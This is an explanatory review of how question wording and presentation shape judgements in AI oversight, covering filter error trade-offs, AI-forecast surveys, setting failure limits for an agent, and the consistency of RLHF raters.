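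Evidence that icon arrays work better than other graphics is mixed. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised online survey from 2025, participants preferred an array of 100 human figures to the alternatives, which included pie charts, and read it correctly more often. But the 2021 comparison with bar graphs found little evidence that icon arrays help people who struggle with numbers or graphs. It cites a survey in which people enrolled in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, understood bar graphs better.

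Icon arrays may affect feelings as well as understanding. Participants in *Too Worried to Judge* found the icons easier to understand than written frequencies. They gave different ratings to risks of 20% and 33% when they saw icons, but equivalent ratings when they read frequencies. The icons also had a stronger emotional impact. A row of red figures may therefore make a reader more cautious as well as making the proportions clearer.

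Icon arrays can also mislead when their icons stand for different numbers of requests, a problem that matters more for AI. For the filter, an engineer could draw one array of 100 harmful requests and another of 100 ordinary requests. Because there were 99 times as many ordinary requests as harmful ones, each icon in the second array would stand for 99 times as many requests as an icon in the first. Moving from A to B would show 7 fewer errors in the first array and 8 more in the second, making the exchange look almost even when it isn't. To be comparable, the icons have to come from the same stream of traffic, which would take a single array of 10,000. Where failures are rare, counts in a table are usually the better choice.

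Medical findings about misreading denominators should apply fairly well to board members, who do the same arithmetic as patients. Findings about worry or willingness to change one's habits are less useful, because a patient chooses for their own body, sometimes under great strain, while a board chooses for strangers and can postpone the vote to run another test. AI developers also have much weaker data than doctors do for many of the risks that concern them most, and a careful layout can make a poor estimate look more reliable than it is.

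### Getting people to think again

If framing effects come from quick impressions, slowing people down should reduce them. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* (Bogdanov, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the evidence. Three papers found a smaller effect when participants had to give reasons for their choice. Two found a larger effect under time pressure, but another found the opposite. Making people hold other material in memory while they chose should also limit careful thought, but it did not increase the effect.

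A board may as well ask its members for reasons, since doing so takes little effort and leaves a record that others can check. But members who have read only about harmful requests being stopped will probably give reasons about that. A form that asks for the best reason on each side would guard against this better than one that asks members to justify their vote.

The same problem limits how much extra time helps. According to one theory that Bogdanov and colleagues discuss, people correct a first impression only when something alerts them to a conflict. Nothing in a single version of the disease problem does that, so a reader can think about 200 saved lives for an hour without considering how the choice would feel if it were described in terms of deaths.

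Answering both versions separately can alert people to the effect of the wording. A board member could vote on the gain wording on Monday and the loss wording on Thursday, then explain any difference. Unlike a two-sided display, this shows who is sensitive to the wording and on which questions. But a member who remembers Monday's vote may simply repeat it, so matching votes are only weak evidence that the wording had no influence. Differing votes are more informative, although McKenzie and colleagues found with ground beef that many people keep their differing answers after seeing the descriptions side by side. For an important decision, it makes sense to collect the two answers separately before discussing a sheet showing both wordings.

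Incentives are hard to use because neither answer to the disease problem is correct, so an experimenter could pay participants only for consistency. Personal stakes don't obviously reduce the framing effect either. In Gaines's pandemic survey, respondents who knew someone who had died showed no sign of a smaller framing gap than other respondents.

Direct experience looks more promising for attribute framing. Kühberger cites work from 2023 in which the effect shrank or vanished when people could try a product as well as read about it. By analogy, a board could read some of the requests a filter blocked before reading its error rate. Someone other than the engineer proposing the setting should choose those requests at random, or the examples will be another one-sided description.

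### Whether skill protects people

Some abilities might still protect people from framing effects. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, is a plausible candidate because it correlates with general intelligence. But in 2010 Jonathan Corbin and colleagues reported that, in a small study, people with more working memory showed a larger framing effect. Corbin later joined Bogdanov and others in a preregistered replication, for which they published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They tested 425 North Americans on three working-memory tasks and six framing problems about human lives.

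The relation did not reappear, and framing effects were about the same at every level of working memory. The data were 3 to 10 times as likely if there was no relation as if there was one. All of this applies to people who see only one version. In the studies that found more able people resist framing, participants saw both versions, and even then the results are mixed. So ability may help people notice an inconsistency when they can compare the two versions.

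Reviews disagree somewhat about whether skill with numbers affects people's susceptibility to framing. Kühberger finds little effect in risky choices, while the 2012 review of visual aids associates poor numeracy with greater susceptibility in health information. Both could be right, because the tasks differ. A person can do the subtraction in the disease problem correctly and still dislike the word "die", but comparing 5 in 100 with 20 in 800 is mostly arithmetic.

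*Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* tested students and residents in Argentina before and after teaching them statistics. The teaching reduced the students' errors on a problem about sample size, but only partly reduced the residents' errors. On a risky choice with equivalent options, the students at first showed the usual framing effect, then reversed it after learning about probability. Their choices therefore still depended on the wording, although the researchers present the reversal as a success.

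Expertise seems to help when it supplies a missing comparison, as it did for the basketball followers in Leong and colleagues' study. A board reviewing a new kind of risk has no such comparison to draw on, however qualified its members are.

### How people respond to an AI system's stated accuracy

Several experiments have described an AI system's performance as a success rate to some participants and as an error rate to others. The early results are mixed. In one experiment, people who read that a decision aid was right in 8 of 10 cases accepted its recommendations more often than people who read that it was wrong in 2 of 10. In another, by Kim and Song, participants solved a desert survival problem with help from an AI system described as having either 80% accuracy or a 20% error rate. Recent summaries of Kim and Song's findings differ. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices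 regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, say that the positive wording led to more acceptance, while Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, say that the wording made no difference. Both papers report that people accepted the advice most readily when they had no performance figures.

In their own test, Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to classify fictitious tissue samples as healthy or diseased, with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was wrong for 10 of the 60 samples, always those with the same mixture of dark and light cells. Beforehand, some students had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some had read neither. On the samples with bad advice, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%.

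The data do not establish the abstract's conclusion that stressing the risk of error worked better than stressing accuracy, because the two informed groups did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was that, in the second half of the assisted trials, students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than students who had read nothing. The students' later estimates also do not follow the usual pattern of attribute framing. Those who had read "80% correct" put the system's error rate at 35% on average, while those who had read "20% wrong" put it at 27%. The true figure was about 17%. The experiment does support giving people some performance figure.

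There is better evidence for a plain warning. In a second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, half read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Those who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the samples with bad advice, compared with about 30% for the others. The difference persisted after the experimenters switched the AI system off, at roughly 14% against 28%, so the warning also reduced how much people absorbed the system's bias. In a third experiment, people who worked without any AI advice made fewer errors than even the warned group, so the warning only partly offset the effect of the bad advice. Because the warning was about mistakes by AI systems, an organisation should not assume that warning people about the influence of wording would work equally well.

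Accepting a single recommendation is some way from setting policy. Hunsicker and colleagues came closer by asking 468 online participants to act as the deployer, the person or organisation that decides which system to use. Each chose one of three systems for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice:

- System A was right 75% of the time and fully transparent.
- System B was right 85% of the time and partly transparent.
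- System C was right 95% of the time and not transparent at all.

Half the participants read accuracy rates, and half read error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%. The researchers expected error rates to push people towards the more accurate systems. The results leaned slightly that way but were not significant. The odds of choosing greater accuracy were 0.81 times as high with accuracy rates as with error rates, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 1.14. A moderate effect remains possible, since at the lower end of that interval error rates would raise the odds by about 70%. The field of use had a clearer influence, with the odds of choosing greater accuracy nearly twice as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring.

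Wording did change what participants thought of the system they had chosen. On five-point scales, those who had read accuracy rates rated its competence 0.17 points higher and their trust in it 0.18 points higher. These differences are small, but they could matter after the purchase, when somebody has to decide how closely to monitor the system. Wording may have affected the choice itself less because participants saw all three systems together on one page. They could judge each system against the others, so they had less need to infer a standard from the wording.

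The same experiment tested accountability by telling some participants that they alone were responsible and would have to justify their choice. These participants tended to favour accuracy, but the effect was present or absent depending on whether the researchers excluded people who had failed to notice the instruction, so the researchers declined to interpret it.

Emphasis framing of AI systems may have stronger effects than switching between success and error rates. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) controlled the underlying model and varied how capable participants believed it to be. Their evaluations reflected those expectations more than the model's performance. In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) ran an online experiment with 592 people on a consumer decision about electricity. Framing changed how participants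 perceived the AI system's characteristics, even though the facts stayed the same. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath found that framing also affected how people worked with an AI helper on a complex choice and predicted how well they chose.

Professional experience may offer some protection against bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. In two of them, experts were less likely than others to follow the incorrect advice. However, those studies varied whether the advice was correct, not how it was worded.

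There is little direct evidence about AI overseers. The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers making decisions with no consequences, and even Hunsicker and colleagues' deployers were members of the public who spent about seven minutes on the task. None of these studies tested a safety board, a regulator or a team deciding on a release. The case for two-sided sheets in AI oversight rests mainly on risky-choice experiments, evidence from medicine, and the fact that the sheets take almost no effort to produce.

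### A two-sided sheet for the filter

A better sheet for the board begins with every outcome under both settings, counted over the same 10,000 requests.

| Out of 10,000 requests | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 90 | 97 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 3 |
| Ordinary requests passed | 9,702 | 8,910 |
| Ordinary requests wrongly blocked | 198 | 990 |

The table is complete, but it leaves the board to work out the exchange between the settings. The sheet should state it:

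> Moving from A to B stops 7 more harmful requests and wrongly blocks 792 more ordinary ones, about 113 for each extra harmful request stopped. Moving from B to A lets through 7 more harmful requests and avoids wrongly blocking 792 ordinary ones.

The second sentence adds no facts, but without it the sheet would present A as the starting point. The 792 wrong blocks would then look like a loss, and the board might weigh them more heavily than if it had started from B. If one of the settings is already in use, the sheet should include that fact.

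The board is deciding whether to stop seven more harmful requests by choosing B over A, which would mean wrongly blocking 113 more ordinary requests for each of the seven. Presenting only B's average would hide this. Across the whole test, B wrongly blocks about 10 ordinary requests for each harmful one it stops, which may sound acceptable, but that average includes the 90 harmful requests that A already stops with about 2 wrong blocks each.

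That figure also depends on how common harmful requests are. They made up 1% of the test. If they make up 0.1% of real traffic and the filter's error rates stay the same, the figure rises to about 1,140 wrong blocks for each extra harmful request stopped. Test sets often contain a larger share of harmful requests than real traffic does, because engineers need enough of them to measure how well a filter handles them. The board should therefore see the figure calculated for the traffic it expects.

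The estimate of 113 also rests on only seven harmful requests. Suppose that B stops everything A stops, and that the 100 harmful requests in the test are a random sample of those the filter will receive. The extra share that B catches could then plausibly be from about 3% to 14%, which means roughly 57 to 277 wrong blocks for each extra harmful request stopped. A sheet that gives the board the figure 113 without this range overstates the precision of the test.

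Finally, the engineers should attach the seven harmful requests and a random sample of the 792 wrongly blocked ones. The counts give all harmful requests equal weight, but the board can weigh them by severity. Few members would accept 792 wrong blocks to stop seven requests for insulting limericks, but many would if one of the seven were for help making a nerve agent.

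## Asking people for probabilities, dates and risk limits

Some decisions require overseers to supply a figure themselves rather than compare figures they are given. They may have to estimate the chance that a system will cause serious harm or the year it will be able to do a certain job, or set an acceptable failure rate. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the procedure of obtaining and recording such answers. Changes in elicitation doubled the forecast in one survey and divided it by several hundred thousand in another.

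### Fixing the years or the probabilities

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023. The answers are out of date as forecasts but remain good evidence about the effects of question wording, because randomly chosen groups of respondents received different versions of many questions.

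One survey question was about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the people who received it gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with a settled forecast could answer both versions from the same curve of probability over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves in each group. The average reached 50% after 34 years in the group given fixed periods, and after 17 years in the group given fixed probabilities.

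Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found this gap in the raw answers, so curve fitting did not create it. People who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. People who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

The format affected the forecasts more than a year of real change did. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the combined forecast from both formats moved from 2060 to 2047. The real change was still visible, since even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. An organisation that tracks its overseers' estimates can therefore learn something from the trend if it keeps the format the same.

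Part of the explanation may be that the way a question is asked implies assumptions. Asking in what year the chance of an event will reach 90% presupposes that it will get that high. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would be able to feel and perceive. People who were asked to give years for fixed probabilities could not answer "never", but when asked separately, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that it would never happen. Someone who believes that cannot name a year for a 90% chance, because the probability never rises above 75%. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made the forecasts earlier.

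Even so, they found no significant difference between the formats in people's median forecasts (p = 0.88). Analysts therefore can't assume that the doubling in the larger survey applies to every question and correct for it. They have to ask a particular question both ways to find out whether the format affects the answers.

Little evidence shows which format is more accurate. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 when the form fixed the probabilities and 0.26 when it fixed the values. Fixed probabilities therefore seem better for identifying good forecasters, but they may not produce better forecasts, since the researchers scored the two formats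 with different measures. Some people also gave impossible answers to the fixed-probability questions, such as a lower value at 75% than at 50%, though software can catch that mistake while they fill in the form.

### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Another group in the 2023 survey forecast when machines could do every occupation, again better and more cheaply than human workers. Their average forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. This is odd because occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than 60 years in the surveys of 2016 and 2022.

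Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. They say that it would seem to be a framing effect insofar as the two questions refer to the same event, but respondents may not have seen tasks and occupations as so closely connected. Some may have taken a "task" to be narrow and well specified, and an occupation to include responsibilities that nobody could list.

The questions differed in two other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. To separate these influences, a survey would have to ask about both tasks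 and occupations with and without the assumption, and with and without the preliminary questions.

Until somebody does that, quoting either date alone is misleading. Adamczewski found that people reported the tasks figure far more widely than the occupations figure. He combined the two sets of answers into one curve, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends quoting two such points instead of a single median year. This makes it harder to quote the results selectively, but it doesn't show what respondents thought they were forecasting.

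### Four questions about extinction

The survey's questions about catastrophe gave steadier results. One asked respondents to suppose that machines would at some point be able to do every task better than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Each respondent also received one of three direct questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

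- 47% gave at least a 10% chance when the question named future AI advances as the cause.
- 51% did so when it named human inability to control future AI systems.
- 41% did so when it named AI advances again but set a limit of 100 years.

The medians were all 5% or 10%. Some of the differences are reasonable, since a time limit should lower the answer. Extinction through loss of control should not be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one of the ways they could cause it. But the difference between those two answers was 4 points, from groups of 661 and 1,321 people, and could easily be chance.

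The 38% is harder to explain. Most people presumably count extinction as "extremely bad", and the question assumed that such machines would exist one day, so the answers should have been higher than those to the direct questions. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered the figure for the worst one, because every point given to it had to come from another.

Half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw a definition with an extra example, about bias. Their answers were no different from the other half's.

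### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The extinction questions all asked for ordinary percentages. Changing the scale can matter much more. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the median graduate put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. This answer didn't look strange, since it fell between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

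The Institute then asked the same public sample again in a different format. It gave ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. People then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

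This comparison both changed the format and added the examples, so it cannot show how much each contributed. People were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new form as a hint that their first answers were too high. A later survey gives some evidence about the examples. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described it in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. Karger points out that these people may be badly calibrated, or may only mean that they think the risk is very low.

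Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the format. Doing so would take four groups, with each format shown with and without examples. The format could plausibly matter by itself, because most percentages in daily life lie between 1 and 99, and 1 in 15 million is awkward to write as a percentage (0.0000067%). Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

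Switching between 5% and "1 in 20" is equivalence framing, but giving people a list of examples is not, because the examples supply facts that many people don't know. Changing an estimate after learning a fact can be reasonable. Karger demonstrated this with his interviewer, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the real figure at about 1 in 50,000. The example helped in this case, but he did not know whether examples help on average, and there is no record of past extinctions to check an estimate of human extinction against.

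The Institute had not yet tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. It may affect their answers less, since many have already thought about the risks and are used to small probabilities. But the public's answers fell so far that a much weaker effect on experts could still change a policy. If experts' estimates fell by a factor of only 1,000, their 6% would become about 1 in 17,000.

There are plans for better methods but few results. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) proposed giving people a comparison risk and asking only whether the risk they are estimating is higher or lower, and testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, for instance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then narrowing it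 down. By September 2024, a project led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others. Karger did not yet know whether those differences would persist.

Replacing the numbers with phrases such as "very unlikely" would hide the problem without solving it. Barbara Mellers, Jeffrey Friedman and others found that verbal phrases and scales with too few categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate, according to a summary from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Precise numbers helped especially with very rare events.

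### Reporting the question that people answered

A report can misstate the result of a careful elicitation. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first findings of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts about AI progress. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030, and the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the experts had answered a different question. The form had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match.

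A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. The share she should expect is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.225

or about 23%, more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress. Another expert could give the same answer because she thinks the chance really is 23% and trusts the panel to recognise rapid progress when it sees it.

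The Institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but it can count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them best. Karger cites an experiment in which 500 people predicted what superforecasters would say, and their forecasts were about as accurate as those of another 500 whom the researchers paid for accuracy. Both groups did better than people with no incentive. This supports predicting other people's forecasts as an incentive, but the people in the experiment were predicting probabilities, whereas the panel was predicting votes. By early December the Institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

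Bouchard had also complained that the slow scenario already included much progress, such as AI systems able to do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. With no slower option, the list might make rapid progress seem more likely. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. A single version of the question cannot show whether the list had this effect. The author said that the Institute was running framing tests within the panel.

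### Asking for a tolerable failure rate

Unlike a forecast, which may eventually prove right or wrong, a risk limit has no correct value. Many overseers will never have thought about whether they would accept one failure in a thousand or one in a million. Their limit may be a constructed preference, meaning that they form it while answering, so the question can influence it. A good procedure should show overseers that influence and leave them with a limit they still accept. The procedure below combines ideas from the research on forecasts, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

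Suppose a company runs an agent that organises customers' files and carries out 50,000 tasks a day. The company's head of safety has to set a limit on wrongful deletions, in which the agent permanently deletes a file the customer wanted to keep.

The interviewer starts by asking the head of safety for the same risk limit in two formats, without giving examples. On Monday she writes 0.1% on a form as the highest acceptable percentage of tasks with a wrongful deletion. On Thursday she completes "no more than 1 task in X" with 100,000, which is 0.001%, a limit 100 times stricter.

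The interviewer should next present reference risks, some higher than both answers and some lower. For example, the company's records might show that customers wrongly delete their own files in 1 task in 500, that trained staff do so in 1 in 8,000, and that faulty storage destroys a file in 1 in 2 million. If she chooses the highest or lowest risk on the list, the interviewer should extend the list and ask again, since Karger's respondents often chose the lowest number offered. Somebody with no stake in the launch should choose the references, because an engineer who wanted a loose limit could list only the mistakes of careless customers.

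The interviewer then converts the rates into expected counts. The last column is based on the assumptions that failures are independent and that a customer gives the agent 1,000 tasks a year.

| Rate | Wrongful deletions a day | Wrongful deletions a year | Customer's chance of at least one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Monday's answer) | 50 | 18,250 | 63% |
| 1 in 8,000 (trained staff) | about 6 | about 2,300 | 12% |
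| 1 in 100,000 (Thursday's answer) | one every two days | about 180 | 1% |

The interviewer can now show her that her answers conflict, since she accepted 50 wrongful deletions a day on Monday and only one every two days on Thursday. Averaging them would be a mistake, because it would produce a limit she hasn't endorsed. The ordinary average is about 25 deletions a day, which hardly reflects the stricter answer. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease as equal steps, is 5 a day. The same choice between averages arises when a company combines limits from several people, and Adamczewski shows how much it can matter for forecasts. Averaging 0.1% and 10% gives 5.05% by the ordinary method and 1.0% by the geometric mean of the odds.

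To revise her answer sensibly, she needs to know how many more customer confirmations a stricter limit would require. Suppose the agent can reach 1 in 20,000 by asking customers for confirmation on 4% of tasks, or 2,000 times a day, but reaching 1 in 100,000 would require it on 30%, or 15,000 times a day. She settles on 1 in 20,000, which means 2.5 wrongful deletions a day, or about 900 a year. She chooses it because the agent should do better than trained staff, and because on Thursday she had written 100,000 only to mean "hardly ever". The company should record both original answers, the references, the final limit and her reason. If she had been unable to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, it should record that range, because a single figure would overstate her certainty.

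Pinsent suggested comparing related answers as another check. If the head of safety also sets a limit of 1 in 25,000 for wrongful deletions of financial records, her two limits together would allow 80% of all wrongful deletions to involve financial records. If she didn't mean that, she can change either limit.

Finally, the company has to test whether the agent meets the limit. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 20,000, it would need about 60,000 representative test tasks with no wrongful deletions. If it ran only 5,000 and saw none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700, or 30 wrongful deletions a day.

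## Collecting comparisons and ratings from raters

A rater works through many comparisons in a sitting and usually sees each pair only once, whereas a head of safety setting a single limit can take a week over it and revise her answer. If the framing of a question influences the rater's answer, nobody has an obvious chance to notice, and the training data will reflect that influence as well as the rater's own views.

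### Preferences formed while answering

The classic evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave people pairs of bets in which one offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. An example would be an 80% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $80, which are worth the same on average. Many people picked the safer bet when they chose between the two, yet put a higher price on the riskier one when they valued each bet separately. Someone who already had a ranking would have given the same order both times. A common explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they name a price, because both are sums of money, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose.

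Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options to report, so they put a preference together from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The question helps determine which considerations seem relevant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this argument to RLHF. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. They are concerned about judgements on harm, political neutrality or controversial advice, where reasonable standards conflict and the rater may never have thought about the case. For example, if a user asks whether a friend drinks too much, and one answer is frank while the other is tactful, the rater has to decide on the spot how much frankness matters.

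People also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session, keeping the facts the same but shuffling their order and the patients' positions on the page. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions and found that, on average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time. People were most consistent when seven of the eight listed facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly divided.

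Any test of wording needs a baseline for how often raters change their answers when the wording stays the same. If 15% of raters change their answer when a question is reworded, and 12% change it when they see the same words again, the rewording accounts for only about 3 percentage points.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a comparison similar to Lichtenstein and Slovic's on the kind of data used in RLHF. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of model answers in two formats. In one, the students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and picked one or neither. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences, the same student's two judgments of a pair agreed in 60% of cases. In another 28%, one format gave a preference and the other a tie. In the remaining 12%, the two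 formats gave opposite preferences.

Some of these mismatches may be ordinary inconsistency, because the students didn't repeat either format. But the format seems to have influenced which pairs people found difficult, since only about a quarter of the pairs that strongly divided students in one format also did so in the other. Developers generally collect pairwise choices because they expect them to be more reliable than scores, but agreement between students was similar in both formats (59% for choices and 54% for scores). Choosing and scoring are different tasks, so changing the format is not equivalence framing. But if a rater's preference depends on the task, there is less reason to expect it to stay the same when the wording changes.

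### Which answers are preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four kinds. They illustrate these kinds with PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of conversations with language models, in which some people scored exactly the same reply more than once.

| Kind of response | Example | One rater's scores out of 100 | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no view but answers anyway | An ordinary reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
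| Constructed preference | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misread the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 | Repair the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, though it may be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

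The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures cover only inconsistent answers, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the whole dataset reflects real preferences. They also depend on the researchers' judgement of what a person could plausibly care about. For example, a rater who gave the greeting 10 may have misread the scale, which would make the score an artifact.

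To sort responses more systematically, Ghafouri and colleagues propose tests of consistency. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or ask about several items that involve the same value. The researchers interpret changes over time as a sign of non-attitudes and changes after rewording as a sign of constructed preferences. A rater's score on the rewording test is the share of reworded items to which the rater gives the same answer, or ratings within about 15 points of each other. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project.

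If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative while colleagues take it to mean supportive, none of these repetitions would reveal this, because that rater's answers would be consistent. Detecting the difference requires comparing groups of raters or interviewing them about how they understood the word.

The researchers tried the rewording test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system. They found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, a rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

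The requests in these pairs are not strictly equivalent. Ignoring an alarm differs from disabling a shutdown system. In another pair, both people want to reverse-engineer an app, but only one says that the weaknesses will not be exploited. The last pair contains two harmless but different questions, one about the degrees of Goldman Sachs executives and one about where its chief executive went to college. No one rated the same request twice to provide a baseline. The 16.7% therefore mixes the effect of wording with differences in content and ordinary inconsistency in the ratings.

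The averages are more useful than the share of raters who changed their scores. For the app requests, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average moved by only 1.1 because people moved in both directions. For the reactor requests, 24% changed their score by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Collecting more ratings would smooth out the disagreement about the app, but it would only measure the reactor difference more precisely, because that difference is in the average.

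Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average shift between wordings was 17.7 points on a scale from 1 to 100. One pair showed a significant difference (p = 0.025) and the other did not. However, the reported figures are hard to reconcile. The average and spread imply shifts of about 26 points for one pair and 10 for the other, yet only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed any score by 15 points or more. Both could be true only if those two people changed their scores by almost the whole scale and everyone else moved nearly 15 points in the same direction. The survey is a reason to run a larger one, but its 17.7-point average should not serve as an estimate of how much wording affects ratings.

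The researchers found that removing raters they classed as inconsistent reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variation in a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in that person's ratings of randomly chosen requests. Someone who carefully separated mild from severe requests about self-harm could therefore count as inconsistent. The measure does not test sensitivity to wording.

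The researchers found the reversals by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and recording whether most of them gave a harm score above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from all of them, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The researchers do not explain how they got 18.6% from these counts, though the figure may include both. They also do not report how many verdicts would change if they removed half the raters at random, although some close votes certainly would.

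The filter seems to raise harm ratings. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Dropping one of two equal halves moves the overall average by only half the difference, or about 6.6 points, though the abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering. A developer who applied this filter would probably still get a stricter model, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether it would be a better one.

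### Changing only the question

For a long time, researchers rarely reported the questions they asked raters. Schoch, Yang and Ji, in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, examined 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human judges, only 8 gave the wording of the questions. They warned against questions such as "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?", which presupposes that A is more fluent. Asking how the two sentences compare would avoid this. Their paper was an opinion piece and did not test whether the wording changed the results.

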